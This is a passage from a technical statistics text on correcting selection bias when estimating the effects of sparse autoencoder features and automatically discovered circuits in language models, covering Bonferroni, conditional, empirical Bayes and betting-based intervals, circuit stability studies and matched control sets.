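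In return, the researcher does not need to know the selection rule. The interval is still valid if she chose the feature by reading its top activations while she could see the effects, which no conditional method can handle. She only has to count every feature she might have reported. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) calls this full set of candidates the universe. Counting generously widens the interval only slightly. If she searched ten layers with dictionaries of this size, the half-width rises from 4.67 to 5.12 standard errors, and a million features would need 5.45. She still has a problem if she also tried several output metrics or sets of prompts and cannot say how many.

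Bonferroni makes intervals wider than necessary when many features are near-duplicates, because their errors are correlated. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) describes the usual refinement, which replaces the Bonferroni multiplier of 4.67 with the 95th percentile of the largest absolute error, in standard errors, across all features. The researcher can estimate this percentile by simulation from her saved table of effects. She draws 400 random numbers from a normal distribution, uses them to weight every feature's deviations from its average, records the largest absolute z-score in the dictionary, and repeats this a few thousand times.

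Both versions rely on the normal approximation more than four standard errors from the centre, where it is inaccurate for a feature that fired on only a few prompts.

If she reports only the top-ranked feature, a slightly shorter interval is valid. Zrnic and Jordan quote a result by Benjamini and colleagues that replaces the error rate $\alpha/(2m)$ in each tail with $\alpha/(m+1)$, which gives ±4.52 here. The interval can be shorter because the top-ranked feature's estimate is usually too high. The result requires independent estimates, and estimates for features measured on the same prompts are not independent.

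### False coverage rate

A researcher with a long list of features may accept a few wrong intervals if most are right. The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true effects. Benjamini and Yekutieli's method, as Goeman and Solari describe it, keeps this rate at or below 5% by giving each of the $R$ reported features an ordinary interval with an error rate of $0.05R/m$. The method works for independent estimates, but arbitrary correlations require even wider intervals.

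| Features reported, of 16,384 | Half-width (standard errors) | Half-width (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 2.96 | 0.074 |
| 16,384 | 1.96 | 0.049 |

The intervals become narrower as the list of reported features grows. Goeman and Solari consider this paradoxical because it rewards researchers for reporting more features. A researcher who reports the entire dictionary gets the textbook interval.

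The 5% is also an average over the list, and the misses are concentrated in particular kinds of features. If 100 features pass the threshold of 4, the half-width is 3.61, so any feature with no effect that passes has an interval entirely above zero and is always a miss. The average stays low only because such features are rare on the list. For an individual feature near the threshold, the 5% is a poor guide to the chance that its interval is a miss.

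Conditional intervals also keep the false coverage rate at 5% if the estimates are independent, without a correction for the length of the list. This can fail when the estimates are correlated, because each interval conditions on a different event. Goeman and Solari simulated a lasso with two predictors whose correlation was 0.95, and computed 90% intervals that conditioned only on the selection of each interval's own predictor. Coverage was 94% when the lasso selected both predictors and 39% when it selected just one. The false coverage rate was 13.1% instead of 10%, because a miss counts as 100% false coverage when only one interval is reported. A researcher with strongly correlated features can avoid this by conditioning on the whole list of selected features, but the intervals will be wider.

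### Correcting only for plausible winners

Bonferroni corrects for all 16,384 features even if one of them is so far ahead that no other could have ranked first. Zrnic and Fithian correct only for the features that could plausibly have ranked first. Their method for the top-ranked feature has three steps.

1. Set aside a small part of the 5% error, say 0.5%, and find the simultaneous half-width $q$ for that error rate. For this dictionary, $q$ is 5.12 standard errors.
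2. List every feature whose z-score is within $4q$ of the winner's.
3. Compute a simultaneous interval for the winner over the listed features only, using the remaining 4.5%.

The factor of 4 comes from comparing two scores, each with noise from two draws of the prompts. The true effects lie within $q$ of the observed z-scores, and the z-scores from another draw would lie within $q$ of the true effects. Each score can therefore change by up to $2q$ between draws, and the gap between two scores by up to $4q$.

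In this dictionary $4q$ is about 20 standard errors, so with a winner at 6.0 the list includes every feature and the method doesn't help. If the winner scored 25 (0.63 nats) and all the others were below 4.5, it would be the only feature on the list, and its interval would shrink from ±4.67 to ±2.0. When features are selected by a threshold, the list includes every feature within $2q$ below it, so the threshold would have to be above 10 standard errors for the correction to leave out most features with no effect. A refined interval is never wider than the simultaneous interval it starts from, so its only drawback is the extra computation.

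Zrnic and Jordan's stability-based intervals rely on limiting in advance how much the selection can depend on the data. The researcher adds random noise to the estimates before ranking them. The selection is $\eta$-stable if there is a distribution over the possible choices, depending on the true effects but not on the data, such that with high probability over the data, no choice is more than $e^\eta$ times as likely under the noisy selection as under that distribution, or the reverse. The researcher then computes an ordinary interval with an error rate of about $0.05\,e^{-\eta}$.

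With $\eta = 1$ and half the error budget reserved for the stability guarantee, the interval is only ±2.6 standard errors. But the noise comes from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 9.6 standard errors, and the largest of 16,384 such draws is around 90, so the choice would be practically random. Reducing the noise widens the interval, which reaches the Bonferroni length at $\eta = 9$. Even then, Zrnic and Jordan's condition for picking the observed leader 95% of the time requires a lead of about 26 standard errors, so the method is better suited to a shortlist than to a dictionary.

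### The dispute over coverage

All these methods guarantee coverage averaged over the features that might have been selected. Neufeld and colleagues argue that this average is the wrong target. They applied Bonferroni intervals to the simulation described earlier, in which one candidate has a true value of 4 and the others have 0. The nominal 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value in 98.3% of datasets. Coverage was 100% when the candidate with the real effect ranked first, but 81.1% when another candidate did. The interval is therefore least reliable when the researcher has picked the wrong candidate.

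The shortfall depends on how features are selected. Suppose one of the 16,384 features has a true effect of 6 standard errors and the others have none. A feature with no effect then ranks first in about 3% of draws, and its 95% Bonferroni interval contains zero in about 87% of those. With the fixed threshold of 4 there is almost no shortfall, because about 95% of the features with no effect that pass have z-scores below 4.67, and their intervals contain zero. Coverage is higher for features with positive effects. The shortfall is small here only by coincidence, because of the particular threshold and dictionary size. With a threshold of 4.67 or more, every feature with no effect that passed would have an interval that excludes zero.

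Goeman and Solari argue against conditioning on the selection. They treat selection and correction as one procedure that starts with all the candidates and ends with a set of findings. Any valid conditional method is also valid unconditionally, so a researcher who drops the conditional requirement can look for a procedure that makes all the same findings and possibly more. They prove that such an improvement exists under several general conditions, for example when the search sometimes selects nothing. They also argue that an improvement should be expected, because a search selects features that look promising and conditioning then discards the evidence that made them look promising.

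One simulation tested the top-ranked candidate, or winner, among 100 candidates, of which between 0 and 10 had a true effect of 3 standard errors. The conditional test divides the winner's p-value by the runner-up's and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio is at most 0.05. It lost power as more candidates had real effects, because the runner-up then tended to be strong too. An unconditional test of the winner, which uses a stricter fixed cutoff, produced more findings than the conditional test in every scenario, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule produced the most.

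The running example shows the same weakness: a strong runner-up can make the winner's result non-significant, though it is hardly a reason to doubt the winner. The winner scored 6.0 and the runner-up 4.2, so the ratio of their p-values is 0.00007. If the runner-up had scored 5.8, the ratio would be 0.30 and the conditional test would not be significant, even though the winner's own p-value is one in a billion.

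But the simulation favours the unconditional test, because all its real effects are equally strong and the winner often has only a small lead. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) compares lower confidence bounds for the winner and finds that the better method depends on its lead over the runner-up. By the same formulas, for a dictionary of 16,384 features, the conditional bound is higher than the simultaneous one if the lead exceeds 0.7 standard errors (0.017 nats). With 100 candidates, the lead has to be about 1.0 standard errors. Larger searches therefore favour conditioning, because adding features lowers the simultaneous bound but not the conditional one. Sood also cites simulations by Perry and colleagues which suggest that methods without conditioning may be less powerful.

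Goeman and Solari count findings, while Neufeld and colleagues ask whether the interval is right for the reported feature, so the preceding points do not directly answer Goeman and Solari's argument. A researcher compiling a list of candidates for further study has more reason to accept average coverage than one whose colleagues will build on a single reported effect. Neufeld and colleagues accept that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power, and that unconditional coverage may then be the more realistic goal.

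A researcher who accepts average coverage can also combine the conditional and simultaneous methods. Sood describes splitting the 5% error between a bound from each method and taking the better one. For a two-sided interval, this means computing both intervals at 97.5% and keeping the values they share.

| Observed z-score | Conditional interval (95%) | Bonferroni interval (95%) | Overlap of the two at 97.5% |
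|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | −14.3 to 5.7 | −0.5 to 8.9 | −0.6 to 6.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.6 to 8.0 | 1.3 to 10.7 | 3.2 to 8.2 |

The overlap is a third as long as the conditional interval at 4.2 and only slightly longer than it at 6.0. The hybrid interval of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey always does at least as well as this simple combination, but according to Sood it cannot do much better.

### Methods applied to SAE features

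Interpretability researchers have started to use corrections for many features, mostly to decide which features matter at all.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, then applied a method called model-X knockoffs, which gives each feature an artificial decoy. The decoys have the same correlations with the features and with each other as the originals do, but no link of their own to the sentiment labels. A regression then predicts sentiment from features and decoys together, and each feature's score $W_j$ is the size of its coefficient minus that of its decoy. If a feature has no link of its own to sentiment, its score is as likely to be negative as positive,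 so the number of scores below $-t$ estimates the number of false discoveries among the scores above $t$. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features.

The guarantee requires the decoys to match the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features not selected carry no relevant signal, but a feature can miss the cutoff because the test lacked power. As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the rejected features' scores. Selection alone explains some of this gap, since keeping the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. The scores measure how well a feature predicts the label, so ablating a selected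 feature might not change the model's output.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests ablation effects instead, using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the feature has no effect, like the final wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays fair games. The e-value of a feature with no effect therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The researcher can keep updating the e-value as new prompts come in and stop at any time. To keep the false discovery rate among $K$ candidates at or below $\alpha$, the e-BH procedure reports the largest group of $k$ features whose e-values are all at least $K/(k\alpha)$. This works however the e-values are correlated.

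On a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives an object, Khera's procedure selected 6 of 89 candidate features at a false discovery rate of 5%, so each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none on the same data. In a synthetic test with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries across ten random seeds. The correction covers only the 89 candidates, so a researcher who draws up such a shortlist from the same prompts must also count the features she left out.

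Betting can also produce intervals. The Certified Interventional Fidelity framework of Asiaee reports confidence sequences, which give an interval after every new prompt such that all of them contain the true mean with 95% probability. A researcher can therefore watch the results and stop when the interval is short enough. For scores $B_t$ between 0 and 1, she tests each possible mean $\mu$ by tracking the capital

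$$K_n(\mu) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-\mu)\big),$$

where she chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing $B_t$. If $\mu$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the capital ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. The interval consists of every $\mu$ whose capital is still below 20.

Asiaee compared these betting sequences with simpler ones based on Hoeffding's inequality, which use only the range of the scores. The test used circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, again on the task of naming a recipient. The score was the share of its normal behaviour that the model recovered when the circuit's activations from a corrupted prompt were replaced with those from a clean one. All the circuits had average scores between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding intervals were ±0.070 and the betting intervals ±0.005. Showing that the 13-head circuit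 recovered at least 90% of the behaviour took 1,875 prompts with Hoeffding and 102 with betting. For a small image classifier, showing that a pruned copy agreed with the original in at least 90% of trials took 1,141 runs with Hoeffding and 64 with betting.

Each of these intervals is for a single quantity. For a search over $K$ components, Asiaee suggests giving each component an error rate of $0.05/K$, which raises the required capital from 20 to about 330,000 for the full dictionary. Other options are to stop sampling clearly weak candidates early or to control the false discovery rate. Effects in nats have no fixed range, so the researcher would also have to clip them. With effects clipped to between −2 and 2 nats, 400 prompts and the Bonferroni correction, even a Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed in advance would be ±0.52 nats, over four times as wide as the normal-theory interval.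 The betting version adapts to the actual variance and would be much narrower. Either interval is for the average clipped effect.

In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses SAE features for social science. The method records whether each feature fires on each text, and the researcher then tests, for example, whether an experimental treatment changed how often each feature fires in people's written answers. The tests control the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries and allow arbitrary dependence between features. With a Bonferroni version of this idea, allowing up to four wrong intervals in the dictionary instead of none reduces the half-width only from 4.67 to 4.3. Carlson's procedure can gain more because it approximates the joint distribution of the test statistics instead of guarding against the worst case. The tested quantities describe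 the texts and don't measure what a feature does inside the model.

### Detecting an effect and measuring it

Evidence that a feature has an effect gives little information about the size of that effect. The feature with a z-score of 6.0 passes every test in this section, but the upper end of its Bonferroni interval, 0.267 nats, is eight times the lower end, 0.033 nats. With enough prompts, even a negligible effect would pass. With 160,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.00125 nats, and an effect of 0.01 nats would have a z-score of 8. A list with a false discovery rate of 10% can consist almost entirely of real effects and still overstate most of them, because it includes only features whose estimates passed a cutoff.

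A researcher can use tests to assess the size of an effect if she changes the hypothesis. She can test whether the effect is at most 0.05 nats, or whatever minimum she considers important, instead of whether it is zero. Testing every possible value this way produces a confidence interval, as in Asiaee's framework. Knockoffs cannot be used this way because their scores are differences between regression coefficients and are not measured in nats.

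### Shrinking estimates towards the rest of the dictionary

The other z-scores in the dictionary contain information about how large effects usually are. Suppose true effects $\theta$ vary across features with some distribution $g$, the prior, and each z-score is $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. The density of z-scores across the dictionary is then $f(z) = \int \varphi(z-\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta$. Differentiating it gives

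$$f'(z) = \int (\theta - z)\,\varphi(z-\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta = f(z)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid z]-z\big),$$

and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\ln f(z).$$

The average true effect of features with a given z-score depends only on how quickly the density of z-scores, $f$, falls at that point. If it falls steeply, most features there got their scores by chance, and the correction is large. Empirical Bayes methods use the dictionary to estimate either $f$ or the distribution of true effects, $g$.

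Suppose that 0.1% of the features, about 16, have real effects, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 8 (a standard deviation of 0.07 nats), and the rest have none. Then about two features should pass the threshold of 4, as in the running example. A feature that scores 4.2 could be one with a real effect or one with none.

- Features with no effect have a density of $0.999 \times \varphi(4.2) = 5.89 \times 10^{-5}$.
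- Features with a real effect have z-scores with variance $8 + 1 = 9$, so their density is $0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\varphi(4.2/3) = 4.99 \times 10^{-5}$.

A feature at 4.2 standard errors therefore has a 54% chance of having no effect. If its effect is real, the expected size is $\tfrac{8}{9} \times 4.2 = 3.7$ standard errors, so the overall estimate is $0.46 \times 3.7 = 1.7$, or 0.043 nats instead of 0.105. The central 95% of the distribution runs from 0 to 5.2 standard errors. A feature at 6.0 has only a 0.03% chance of having no effect. Its estimate is 5.3 standard errors, or 0.133 nats, and the 95% interval is 3.5 to 7.2 standard errors.

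These intervals are shorter than the conditional ones, and much shorter at 4.2, because the prior gives almost no probability to an effect of −14. Most methods of this kind also outperformed conditional maximum likelihood at the strict threshold in the genetics comparison by Forde and colleagues.

Bayesians often argue that such estimates need no correction for selection. Selection depends only on the data, so once the data are known, learning that a feature was selected adds no information about $\theta$. If true effects follow the prior, 95% of the intervals at each z-score contain the true effect, and so do 95% of the intervals for any set of features the researcher picks by looking at the scores.

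A Bayesian interval needs no correction for selection only if its prior matches the actual distribution of effects. A flat prior, which treats an effect of 1,000 standard errors as no less likely than one of zero, gives the textbook interval, so by the same argument the textbook interval would need no correction. The argument is valid, but a flat prior is so wrong for a dictionary of mostly weak features that the interval fails as badly as before. An empirical Bayes analysis corrects for selection through its estimated distribution of effects, so any error in that estimate carries over into the correction.

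The data may not determine the prior well enough. The shrinkage at 4.2 and 6.0 depends on the tail of the distribution, where the running example has only two features, so it depends heavily on the shape the researcher assumes for the real effects.

| Features with real effects | Standard deviation of real effects (nats) | Features expected to pass | Estimate at 4.2 (nats) | Estimate at 6.0 (nats) |
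|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.071 | 1.3 | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| 16 | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| 33 | 0.071 | 3.5 | 0.059 | 0.133 |
| 66 | 0.043 | 2.0 | 0.047 | 0.113 |

All four priors are compatible with two features passing, but their estimates at 4.2 vary by a factor of two. An interval based on one estimated prior ignores this uncertainty and is too short. The 16,384 z-scores also come from the same 400 prompts, so they determine the distribution less precisely than independent scores would. A dictionary in which hundreds of features pass would give a much more reliable estimate if their errors are not too strongly correlated.

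Even the correct prior guarantees coverage only on average over features. Under the worked example's prior, the interval for a feature whose true effect is 10 standard errors (0.25 nats) contains that effect in about 80% of draws, because the method pulls the estimate towards more typical values. Average coverage is still 95% because such features are rare under this prior, but they are the ones that a search for the most important features is meant to find.

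## Circuits chosen by a search

The corrections described so far apply to the estimated effects of single features, which a researcher could have defined before searching. A circuit search returns a set of parts, and the reported figure usually describes the whole set, for example how closely the model's answers match its original answers when only those parts run normally. Selection also makes this figure look too good, but the bias is harder to correct.

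### The effect of a set

Suppose two attention heads each supply the right answer, and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both raises the loss by 1 nat. Ablating heads one at a time therefore doesn't reveal the pair's effect.

The effect of a set also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Most automated searches choose edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. In a study described below, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran only a shared core of edges in the language model Pythia-1.4B, and the model got 12% of answers right. When they also kept every other edge from the same components active, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher.

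Each possible set of edges has its own population effect, and the researcher doesn't know which one to estimate until the search returns a circuit. Tibshirani and colleagues say the equivalent interval in stepwise regression "covers a moving target", because the meaning of a coefficient depends on which predictors entered before it. Correcting for every possible set of edges would make the intervals too wide to be useful. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found a circuit of 68 edges among the roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small. A Bonferroni correction over all sets of 68 edges would need intervals of ±31 standard errors, compared with ±4.67 for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

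### A greedy search

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, the search that found this circuit. It needs pairs of prompts, one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Let $D(H)$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and its predictions when only the edges in $H$ carry their normal values.

1. Start with all edges in $H$, so that $D(H) = 0$.
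2. Working backwards from the output, take the next edge $e_t$ and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that the search has already removed stay removed.
3. Measure the added damage, $\delta_t = D(H \setminus e_t) - D(H)$.
4. If $\delta_t$ is below a threshold $c$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Go to the next edge.

The selection event is one inequality per edge:

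$$\delta_t < c \ \text{ for every removed edge}, \qquad \delta_t \ge c \ \text{ for every kept edge}.$$

Along the observed path, each $\delta_t$ is an average over prompts. With enough prompts, these averages are approximately normal, and because the inequalities form a polyhedron, the polyhedral lemma applies. To use it, the researcher needs the damage on every prompt at every step, which most searches discard.

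The inequalities also show where the bias comes from. Each removal adds its $\delta_t$ to the total, so the damage of the final circuit $C$ is

$$D(C) = \sum_{t:\ e_t\ \text{removed}} \delta_t.$$

This sum includes only edges whose measured damage fell below the threshold, so it tends to underestimate the true damage. Suppose 200 edges have a true damage exactly equal to the threshold, and each estimate has a standard error of $s$. The search removes about 100 of them, and their measured damage is on average $0.8s$ too low, or $80s$ in total. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is $10s$, so the circuit looks better than it is by 8 standard errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the difference is still 2.4 standard errors.

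The bias, however, comes from the minority of removals near the threshold, and most removals do far less damage. In one Pythia-1.4B circuit from Bayat Makou and colleagues, the search removed about 78,500 edges for a total damage of 0.50, so the average removal added about a hundredth of the threshold.

Each decision in the search depends on the earlier ones. In the two-head example, the search removes the head it tests first, because the second still supplies the answer, and then keeps the second. The kept head has an effect of 1 nat inside the circuit and zero in the full model. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the testing order changed their results.

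### A ranked search

The search in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* has no sequence of decisions. It computes a gradient score $a_e$ for every edge in the intact model, averages the scores over prompt pairs, and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The selection event is

$$\min_{e \in C} |a_e| \;\ge\; \max_{e \notin C} |a_e|.$$

This is the top-$k$ rule again, and a researcher who has saved the scores for every prompt can rerun it in seconds. To get an interval for the measured effect of the whole circuit, she varies that effect, shifts each score according to its covariance with the effect, and records the values at which the top $k$ stay the same.

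This simpler method can miss redundant parts because it scores them in the intact model. Both heads in the example could score near zero, yet a circuit without either would fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from a refined version of this ranking recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four largest of their five models. Greedy circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* recommends ranking first and then running the greedy search on the surviving edges. The selection event for that combination consists of both sets of inequalities.

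### Conditioning on the path or on the final set

Conditioning on every decision of the greedy search gives a valid but usually very wide interval. Suppose 100 decisions were borderline, half of them removals, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 2 standard errors. Suppose also that each has a correlation of 0.1 with the circuit's total damage. Moving the total by about 0.4 standard errors in either direction typically flips some decision, so the truncation set is only about 0.8 standard errors wide. The 95% interval then extends about 9 standard errors to each side of the estimate. About 5% of the information remains, as much as 21 of 400 prompts would provide.

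Conditioning on less normally makes tests more powerful, as it does when the signs are left out of the conditioning in the lasso. Sugiyama, Le Duy and Takeuchi (2020), in *More Powerful and General Selective Inference for Stepwise Feature Selection*, show that tests for a regression that adds one predictor at a time are more powerful when they condition only on the final set of predictors, not also on the order in which the predictors entered.

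This gain is not available for the greedy search above. That search tests each edge once, in a fixed order, so the final circuit shows every decision, and conditioning on the circuit is the same as conditioning on the path. The two differ only when several paths can lead to the same circuit, as in searches that test edges in random order, put edges back, or finish by deleting edges that no longer lead to the output.

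For those searches, the researcher has to find the other paths. In a regression, she can compute them from the saved data, but if the search removes edges in combination, she has to rerun it on the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits. At that rate, 3,000 reruns would take about 29,000 GPU-hours.

Almost none of those reruns would return the same circuit. If a circuit has 100 borderline edges and a rerun chooses each one again with probability 0.9, independently, the chance of getting all of them back is

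$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,$$

or about 0.003%. In 3,000 reruns the researcher should expect 0.08 matches, and collecting 100 matches would take 3.8 million reruns. Edges that newly join the circuit make matches rarer still. Correlation makes them more common, because all edges share the same prompts. In a normal model with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of edges, all 100 return in about 1% of reruns, and with a correlation of 0.5 in about a quarter.

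The ranked search takes little compute to rerun, but it has the same problem, because its exact top $k$ changes whenever one borderline edge crosses the cutoff.

### Coarser targets

The researcher can instead ask about one edge, just as she can ask about one feature instead of a whole list. If the search selects the edge with probability 0.9, about 2,700 of 3,000 reruns include it and 300 do not, which is enough to learn its selection probability. She has to choose a target that does not depend on the rest of the circuit, such as the effect of removing the edge from the full model, because the edge's effect inside the circuit changes whenever the circuit does.

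Some methods report inclusion frequencies directly. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across a family of search settings and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image classifier only if its inclusion probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its circuits from different random seeds had a mean overlap of 0.973. As with attention heads and neurons, a reliably selected edge or component may have only a small effect.

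Another target is the average faithfulness of the circuits that the search returns. If $C(X)$ is the circuit that the search finds on a set of prompts $X$, this target is the average of $D(C(X))$ over new sets of prompts. The search can return a different circuit each time, so the average isn't conditioned on finding a particular one. Repeatedly splitting the prompts in half estimates this average for a search on half as many prompts. To find out how faithful the circuit in her paper is, the researcher still needs to measure it on prompts that the search never used.

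### How stable circuits are

Three studies measured how much circuits change from one search to another. Méloux and colleagues used gradient rankings to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about 1 billion parameters, on three tasks: picking the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and comparing years. They repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset.

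In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the greedy search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three independent draws for each.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven kinds of choice an analyst makes, including the search objective, the replacement values, the metric and the size threshold, when searching for a circuit in GPT-2 small for the task of picking the right name. Each option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

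| Study | What differed between two searches | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap resample | mean 0.56 |
| Méloux and colleagues | New dataset of the same kind | mean 0.79 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | New draw from the same frequency band | mean 0.80 (70M) to 0.39 (1.4B) |
| Mahale | Analytic choices | mean 0.14, median 0.04 |

Circuit membership can be unstable even when the effect of a typical edge in GPT-2 is dozens of standard errors above zero on 400 prompts. Membership depends on an edge's distance from the cutoff, and an edge far above zero can still be close to the cutoff. Gradient scores also vary more from prompt to prompt than real effects do.

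Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from two new datasets agreed far more than circuits from two bootstrap resamples of the same size. Sampling noise alone does not explain this, since the circuits from new datasets should disagree at least as much. Many of the circuits also performed poorly, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work well. For the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

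Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons a circuit may change. The sample may be small or the scores approximate, which better data could fix, or several circuits may satisfy the criteria equally well even with unlimited data. Their measurements are compatible with either. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Even a stable circuit may never recur exactly. If it has 100 certain edges and the 100 borderline ones from the example above, and each rerun adds ten others, the index between two reruns is about 0.83.

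The low overlap Mahale found partly reflects circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Such pairs make up 18% of all pairs. Mahale therefore also turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two random combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. Among circuits of equal size the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes.

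Fixing the random seed, which determined the prompts the search used, lowered the rate of disagreement between statements by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 14. A confidence interval for one of these circuits would therefore leave out the choices that affect the conclusion most. This evidence comes from one model and one task, so the relative sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere.

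### Can different circuits implement one mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a circuit's edges can vary between draws while the underlying mechanism stays the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three draws from the same band. But each circuit was about as accurate on another draw's held-out prompts as on its own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. In the four larger models, a core of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as the full circuits. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands also changed the model's answers as expected if the bands shared a mechanism.

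To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. So the greedy search on the copying task probably picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and small changes in the data determine which one.

The circuits differed in how well they worked on other words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words got 92% right on common words, but circuits found on common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer words gave larger circuits. A researcher who reported one of the smaller circuits as *the* copying mechanism would have overstated how widely it works.

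Mahale rejects the argument as it applies to circuits found with different settings, reasoning that circuits that implemented one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, was only 0.015.

This is strong evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. The smallest circuits were right 51% of the time and may have captured no mechanism. The largest were right 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few failures. Two circuits that share a core could fail on different prompts because of their other edges. The studies are also compatible, because circuits may be interchangeable when one search is repeated on new data but not when the search itself changes.

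A researcher who has found a circuit once can therefore claim more safely that it is faithful on fresh prompts than that each of its edges is important. To name particular edges, she can repeat the search on several draws and report the edges that recur in most of them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

### Matched control sets

An interval for a set's effect does not show whether another set would have done as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its controls. This test is easy to pass because random edges rarely connect into a working path. A harder test uses control sets that resemble the chosen one.

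Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran such a test on attention heads. Early in training, Pythia models continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John" more readily than with "Mary". To find heads that cause this error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model and kept the 21 whose replacement helped the right name on two measures. They then tested this fixed set on prompts with new names and sentence templates. Replacing all 21 outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's (95% interval 0.53 to 1.13).

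Because the selection used separate prompts, this interval needs no correction for the winner's curse. But it would look the same if replacing any 21 highly active heads had this effect. Dahiya and Blondin therefore built 200 control sets by matching each chosen head with others in its layer on six properties. These included how much a head attends to each name, how large its output is, and how directly it promotes the repeated name. On a further set of prompts, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.092, while the control sets had effects between −0.023 and 0.056.

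The comparison shows that the effect is specific to the chosen heads, at least among heads that look similar on those six properties. It does not measure the effect more precisely, and it cannot show that the set is unique or complete. The controls were also at a disadvantage, because all 21 heads that passed the initial screen went into the chosen set and every control consisted of heads that had failed it.

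In a separately trained model of the same size, the advantage nearly disappeared. The chosen set of 12 heads had an effect of 0.319, and the best control had an effect of 0.316. On a stricter measure, which also requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the best control scored 0.250 and the chosen set 0.240. Heads that had failed the screen one at a time could match the chosen heads when replaced together. In the main experiment, the interval for this model's chosen set was 0.004 to 0.362, which excludes zero but does not show that a different set might do as well.

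## Checking that the intervals are calibrated, and reporting them

The corrected intervals for single features are calibrated if the estimates are close to normal, the standard errors are right, and the researcher has described her selection rule correctly. She can't tell from a table of results whether these conditions hold, but she can test them together by repeating her search many times in a setting where she knows the true effects.

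### A calibration experiment

She needs a much larger pool of prompts for this than the 400 in the search, drawn from the same source. She treats this pool as the whole population, so a feature's true effect is by definition its average effect over the pool.

1. Collect a pool of, say, 40,000 prompts and save each feature's effect on every one.
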